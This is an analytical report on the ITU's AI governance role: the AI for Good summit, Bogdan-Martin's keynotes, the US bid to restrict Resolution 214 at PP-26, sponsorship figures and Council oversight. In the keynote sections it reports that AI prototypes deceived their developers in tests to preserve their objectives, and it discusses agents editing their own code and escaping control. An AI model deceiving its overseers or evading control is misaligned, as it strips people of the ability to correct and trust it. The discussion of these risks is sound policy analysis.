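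During the summit week, over 30 organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, objected to the Commission's membership. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) criticises the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation". The membership list largely supports this criticism, as no member's listed post is at a university and only two or three members could count as civil society. The signatories also asked how the Commission would relate to the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel. In its published answer, the Commission says its work will "complement" theirs but doesn't specify how the work will be divided.

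In late June, the AI for Good Global Commission's website listed civil society among the groups the Commission brought together. By August, the Commission had removed the mention of civil society and added that new members would join, with a wider range of perspectives. The change, which may be a response to the letter, made the description more accurate, but the signatories had asked for seats on the Commission.

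### What Bogdan-Martin has said about AI risk

In her 2024 keynote, Bogdan-Martin put inclusion first. She asked audience members to imagine that one of the people sitting next to them had never been online, as was true of a third of humanity. Her three wishes were to use AI to rescue the development goals, to make innovation inclusive, and to make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy. In explaining the third, she discussed deepfakes in an election year, young people's mental health and cybersecurity, which are mostly harms that people cause with AI. She also said that recent progress had brought human-level AI a step closer, but she drew no conclusion about controlling it.

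A year later, in the keynote transcribed in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025), Bogdan-Martin said the biggest risk "isn't AI eliminating the human race" but the race to embed AI everywhere without understanding what that would mean for people and the planet. She then said that some AI prototypes had learned to deceive their own developers in tests to preserve their objectives, and called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems they can't fully control.

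She gave no reason for the ranking, and her own example makes it harder to defend. If a company releases a system that has learned to deceive it, the company is embedding AI without understanding it, so the risk she put first could lead to the one she put lower. But she also said that what kept her up at night was leaving the most vulnerable further behind, and most of the speech was about that.

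In her 2026 keynote, Bogdan-Martin went further on control, saying that agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She added that "some warn" the next AI system could be the last humanity is ever able to control, but did not say she shared this view. In an interview that GZERO Media (2026) published two days later, she said that the warnings about AI "are real" and so are the opportunities, but she was speaking of AI's risks in general.

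### Whether her answers meet the warning

Her first answer was human agency, meaning people's ability to use judgment and take responsibility. Technology, she said, "only has agency if and when we humans decide to give it". That reasonably describes a hospital deciding whether to let software book appointments. But the warning concerns a system that people can no longer stop, and her statement assumes that people would still decide how much agency such a system has. The deceptive prototypes she had described a year earlier are evidence against that assumption. Most of her audience also had no say in whether anyone would build the next system.

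Bogdan-Martin's second answer was to teach AI skills. The ITU's AI Skills Coalition has 70 partners and offers more than 200 courses in 13 languages. Training can teach doctors to question an AI answer that is fluent but wrong, and it may help officials write better laws. But these benefits come slowly, so they may not arrive in time for the next AI system, which was the subject of the warning.

The ITU's new focus group is working on verifiable identities for AI agents, which come closest to addressing loss of control. If banks and hospitals refused to deal with any agent that couldn't prove who was responsible for it, a runaway agent would find it harder to move money or get into important systems, and investigators could trace it more easily. This would limit the damage but not prevent the loss of control. It would also work only if nearly everyone checked identities, and an agent that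 could deceive its developers might be able to steal another agent's credentials.

The warning is about whether to build or release a system that its makers may not be able to control, and none of the three covers that decision. Someone would have to set a test for it and be able to stop a developer who failed. Bogdan-Martin mentioned policy only briefly, as one of several things the audience could work on. Guterres's call for red lines came closer to addressing the decision, although he too left governments to draw them.

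Her answers suit other risks much better. In the same keynote she imagined a pregnant woman asking a chatbot about swollen legs. In English it would probably warn her of pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year, while in Kiswahili it might tell her not to worry. In 2025 she described farmers in West Africa who gave up on an app that kept misdiagnosing their livestock because it had been trained on pictures of foreign breeds. Local data, local developers and trained users could fix both problems.

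### Werner on experts and developing countries

Werner's own slogan is that AI is "too important to be left to the experts", as he told GZERO before the 2025 summit (GZERO Media's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* (2025)). He means that AI affects too much of society for specialists alone to decide its course. In an interview on the website of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, he credited the idea to the experts themselves. The American Bazaar, reporting on one of his talks, adds that the technology keeps changing and that no single government, company or research community can guide it.

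Bogdan-Martin makes much the same case when she asks for every country to have a voice. Werner's version also includes people outside government, which could matter for safety. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, the groups that ranked safety first were mostly non-governmental. The Global Commission fits Werner's slogan poorly, because most of the people it adds to the discussion are company executives. Wider participation can help a society decide how much risk to accept, but keeping control of a very capable system is partly a technical problem that experts will still have to solve.

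Werner is hopeful about AI in developing countries. In an article that the ITU published, he compares AI with mobile money in Kenya, which gave people access to financial services without decades of spending on expensive infrastructure. He thinks AI could follow a similar path, but only if access comes with "skills, standards, and safeguards". Closing the gap between countries was still his theme in September 2026, when he spoke to GZERO at the UN General Assembly about AI's opportunities and risks (GZERO Media's *Can AI work for everyone?* (2026)).

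The comparison is encouraging for small, local tools. Bogdan-Martin's 2026 keynote included one by Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, whose speech recognition system understands Kiswahili and runs offline on cheap devices. The comparison is less encouraging for the most powerful systems, which need large data centres. In 2025 she cited research that found this kind of AI computing power in only 32 countries.

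## Disputes over the ITU's role in AI and the summit's independence

Bogdan-Martin can take AI governance only as far as member states allow the ITU to go. They argued over those limits at PP-26, the Plenipotentiary Conference held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The United States, which had just sponsored her for a second term, wanted the conference to bar the ITU from supporting AI governance at all.

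### What Resolution 214 covers

The argument was about Resolution 214, which governments adopted in Bucharest in 2022. It deals with AI as it relates to telecommunications and other information and communication technologies. The American government helped write it. The conference combined two drafts, Canada and United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) and one from European governments. USCIB, an American business association, listed AI among the subjects that most interested its members that year. In 2024 the United States wanted more ITU work of this kind. Australia, Canada and United States' *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) proposed a further resolution on AI standards for telecoms and cited Resolution 214 in support.

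The ITU applies the resolution broadly. *International Telecommunication Union’s Contribution to the priority theme*, a paper the ITU wrote for a UN commission, describes its whole AI programme as "guided by" Resolution 214. Bogdan-Martin's 2026 report to the ITU Council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, mentions an inventory of more than 100 AI activities. Many clearly concern telecoms, such as using AI to monitor the radio spectrum or find faults in a network. Others are less closely related to telecoms. The ITU runs a course in which officials draw up five-year plans for governing AI, and people from 33 countries attended the first session in October 2025. The ITU and UNESCO also lead the group of UN bodies that wrote the UN's ethical principles for AI.

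Besides Resolution 214, the ITU cites resolutions from its own standards and development conferences as a basis for this work, and its work for the Global Dialogue rests on a UN General Assembly resolution. A ban in Resolution 214 could therefore have given the ITU conflicting instructions, because its own members would have forbidden work that a UN process relied on.

### The American proposal

The United States submitted its amendment late. ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) lists it as posted on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. Anthony Rutkowski, a telecoms consultant, wrote in a CircleID opinion article, *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, that the amendment would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance,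 regulation and ethics.

The effect of the first change depends on what the Americans meant by "superintelligence". The word usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. In that sense, the resolution would no longer have covered the ordinary machine learning that phone companies use, which is the subject of most of the ITU's older AI standards. If the Americans only wanted a new name for AI in general, the change would have made little practical difference, and the ban would have been the important part. Either way, the combination is odd, because the resolution would have named the kind of AI that people most fear losing control of while forbidding the ITU to help governments control it.

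The United States' main submission, *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), explains why the government chose to amend a resolution. The government wanted no changes to the ITU's founding treaties and argued that members could change the agency's direction "more effectively and efficiently" by revising resolutions. This argument doesn't explain why the ITU should stay out of AI governance.

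American officials have been clearer about the general aim. Arielle Roth, head of the US telecoms policy agency, promised to fight any move to make the ITU an internet regulator, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). Eun-Ju Kim, who held senior ITU posts from 2000 to 2025, reported for a Korean news site from the start of the Doha conference that the American representative had opposed a larger ITU role in regulating or controlling AI (김, *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합*, 2026).

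Resistance to a strong UN role in AI predates the Trump administration, as the Devex headline *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* indicates. But the Biden administration also co-wrote Resolution 214, so it could accept AI work at the ITU while opposing wider UN ambitions. The 2026 proposal to write a prohibition into the resolution went further.

There is a reasonable case for a narrower ITU. Kim says the agency can either concentrate on telecoms standards and skills in developing countries or expand into general AI policy. Expanding would duplicate work by other UN bodies and private organisations, spreading money and responsibility thinly. The ITU's expertise is in networks, and it has no special knowledge of how to test a powerful AI model for dangerous behaviour.

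A ban would be a crude way to narrow the ITU's work, though, because the same standard can serve both security and regulation. If the ITU wrote a standard for withdrawing trust from an AI agent that behaves strangely, engineers would call it security, but a regulator could also require banks to follow it. The ban might also have ended the governance course, which governments without an AI policy may want.

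### The other proposals

Rutkowski defends the 2022 text as a global consensus on the ITU's activities and on governments' expectations and concerns. Deleting the shared concerns would have removed part of what governments had agreed on. His argument is strongest against the United States, which had proposed much of the original text. It is weaker against any revision at all, because AI has changed greatly since 2022.

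Five other proposals to amend the resolution came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski calls all five modest. China and India are rivals in many areas, so their joint text probably avoided the most divisive questions. The Americans were isolated, since most of the world's regions wanted to adjust the resolution and only the United States is reported to have wanted a ban.

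*Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, published by CEPA, a Washington think tank that favours American leadership at the ITU, had warned against this approach. It argued that each country has only one vote there, and that the United States would drop out of the discussion if it "reflexively rejects certain phrases or concepts". It recommended building coalitions with other countries in the Americas.

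In Doha, the Holy See also argued for a broader view of AI, without directly answering the American proposal. It asked for AI that serves the human person and for fair access to satellite resources, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede defiende en la conferencia de la UIT en Doha* (2026).

### What the conference adopted

The revised text of Resolution 214 is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the conference's full set of decisions, on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Of the 179 member states that took part, 158 signed the Final Acts. Each signature covers all the decisions, so it doesn't show what that government thought of the AI resolution.

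The best public evidence is the list of agreed priorities in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). On AI, governments agreed to promote "secure and interoperable" use, support international standards and best practices that make networks more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's work on AI.

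The list refers to AI, not super intelligence, so the change of name probably failed. It also leaves out governance, regulation and ethics. The Americans may have negotiated that omission, or the ITU may have kept to uncontroversial subjects in a short summary. The published priorities are close to what the United States had supported at the ITU in 2022 and 2024. They would allow work on secure AI agents, but they give Bogdan-Martin no visible new mandate on governance.

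### An American-sponsored Secretary-General

Washington's support for Bogdan-Martin is largely consistent with its proposal on AI. Roth backed Bogdan-Martin's re-election and opposed a wider role for the ITU in the same statement. A government that wants the agency to concentrate on networks and satellites has good reason to want an experienced telecoms official in charge. Alexander, who also supports Bogdan-Martin, praises her for attracting billions of dollars in pledges to expand internet access and for controlling spending, but does not list AI governance among her achievements.

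But Bogdan-Martin has made governance a much larger part of the summit, and her staff have traced the ITU's interest in the subject to the member states. In a document for the Council, the ITU said the 2022 conference had "sharpened our focus on AI governance". The United States, which helped bring about that focus, later tried to end it.

She avoided the dispute in her opening speech, at least as Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reported it. She asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies that advance faster than institutions can adapt, which either side could accept. Avoiding the dispute was sensible because her election was three days away and a Secretary-General must carry out whatever members decide, but it meant she did not publicly defend the governance work when it was under threat.

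The United States can no longer use Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin's re-election as leverage, so its influence over her second term will come mostly through its seat on the ITU Council.

### Who pays for the summit

The ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026) lists the cash the agency received from sponsors. The entries marked for the 2025 summit add up to about 2.6 million Swiss francs from 36 contributors, roughly half of all the sponsorship money the agency received that year.

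| Country under which the ITU lists the sponsor | Swiss francs | Largest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| China | 760,170 | China Telecom (187,500), China Mobile (161,000), China Unicom (136,000) |
| United States | 740,000 | DLA Piper (250,000), Microsoft (180,000), DeepGreenX (150,000) |
| Switzerland | 552,500 | Foreign ministry (260,000), Deloitte (130,000) |
| United Arab Emirates | 187,500 | Technology Innovation Institute (187,500) |
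| Others, including international bodies | 375,230 | Amazon Web Services (75,000, listed under Luxembourg) |

These figures leave out some related payments, including 45,000 francs from Huawei for a lunch on AI standards and 112,500 from South Korea's science ministry for an AI for Good sponsorship.

No single sponsor paid more than about a tenth of the total, and Chinese and American contributors gave almost equal amounts. The summit would survive if any one sponsor withdrew, which gives it some protection against pressure. Companies as a group have more influence, because the Swiss foreign ministry, the canton of Geneva and France's mission together paid only about a tenth. However, the Chinese state controls the country's three big phone companies, so company and government money are not entirely separate.

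Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear among the summit's sponsors, but Google gave 786,136 francs for AI and robotics training, more than anyone paid towards the summit. The money supports the AI Skills Coalition. Google has a greater commercial interest in teaching people to use AI than in teaching them when to refuse it, so the ITU needs to keep control of what the courses contain.

Deloitte sponsored the summit and also worked with the ITU on the *AI for Good Impact Report*, which covers regulation among other subjects. Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, so the report's readers should know about both the sponsorship and the collaboration.

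### More money for AI for Good

ITU shares the cost of AI for Good with sponsors. More than 40 ITU staff help put together the programme, and in April 2026 the secretariat asked the Council for more money. ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) proposed spending one million francs of the previous year's 11.44 million surplus on AI for Good and other AI work, including discussions of "ethical and inclusive AI".

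The Council agreed to spend part of the surplus on short-term staff for AI for Good, even though the agency was also trying to cut six million francs from its 2026–2027 budget (ITU, 2026). The secretariat had warned that most of the surplus would not recur. Short-term staff can prepare a summit or two, but a surplus is a poor way to pay for work that needs the same experts for years, such as following up on AI safety standards.

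### Oversight by the Council

Australia wanted the Council to supervise AI for Good more closely. According to Kim, Australia's amendment to Resolution 214 called for more transparency about the programme and for sustainable finances. Kim agrees and argues that the ITU should have to show the Council how projects that serve its public image, including AI for Good, relate to its core work, what they cost and what they achieve.

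Bogdan-Martin's own report on Resolution 214 lists media coverage and "viral moments" among the programme's successes, which partly supports the description of AI for Good as publicity. These may attract participants and sponsors, but they don't show whether a project helped anyone or made an AI system safer.

The sponsorship list is a good start on transparency because it names each contributor and the amount, but it doesn't give the summit's total cost or what sponsors received in return. If Australia's proposal led to a yearly account of both, member states could judge whether the summit depends too much on sponsors. None of the priorities published after the conference mentions closer supervision of AI for Good.

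China, Brazil and Cuba, like Australia, wanted clearer finances, and had submitted recommendations on the subject to the Council in April, according to an ITU (2026) listing. ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) records that members at the Council's meeting asked for more openness about short-term contracts awarded without competition. Their request covered the whole agency, but it is relevant to a programme that was about to receive money for short-term staff.

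Kim also cites the ITU's external auditor, Britain's National Audit Office, which approved the agency's 2025 accounts but found that the agency applied its rules inconsistently and checked too little. The auditor also found weak links between the ITU's goals, its spending and its reports on results. Kim adds a figure from the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews how UN bodies are run. By January 2026 the ITU had carried out 40.3% of the recommendations it had accepted from the unit, the lowest share among 28 organisations, whose average was 81.2%.

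Kim is a critic and a former insider. These findings concern the ITU as a whole, so they are not evidence of misspending at the summit. Outsiders cannot easily check the summary of the audit, because the ITU restricts the report on its 2025 accounts to authorised users, according to its document page, ITU (2026). It published the auditor's report on the previous year's accounts, ITU (2025), openly. Bogdan-Martin told the Council in 2026 that the ITU was making "good progress" on transparency, but restricting the newer report weakens that claim.

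### Speakers and the Birhane dispute

The organisers gave stage time to both sponsors and their critics in 2025. *AI for Good Summit 2025*, a viewer's notes by jule4ka, lists Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, among the first day's speakers. It also lists Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal. She compared AI agents, which several sponsors sell, to a master key for everything and asked whether people wanted that.

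Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin who studies the harms of AI, gave a keynote that year and said publicly that organisers had pressed her shortly beforehand to change her slides. She said the changes included removing references to Palestine and Israel and replacing the word "genocide" with "war crimes".

Her complaint is about the organisers and doesn't establish that a sponsor asked for anything. A UN agency has its own reasons to be wary of such a subject, because its member states disagree bitterly over it and also elect the agency's leaders. Companies that do business with the governments involved might prefer silence too. The effect on a speaker is the same in either case. Researchers invited to examine the harms of AI are much less valuable to the summit if they can discuss those harms only where no government or sponsor is likely to object.
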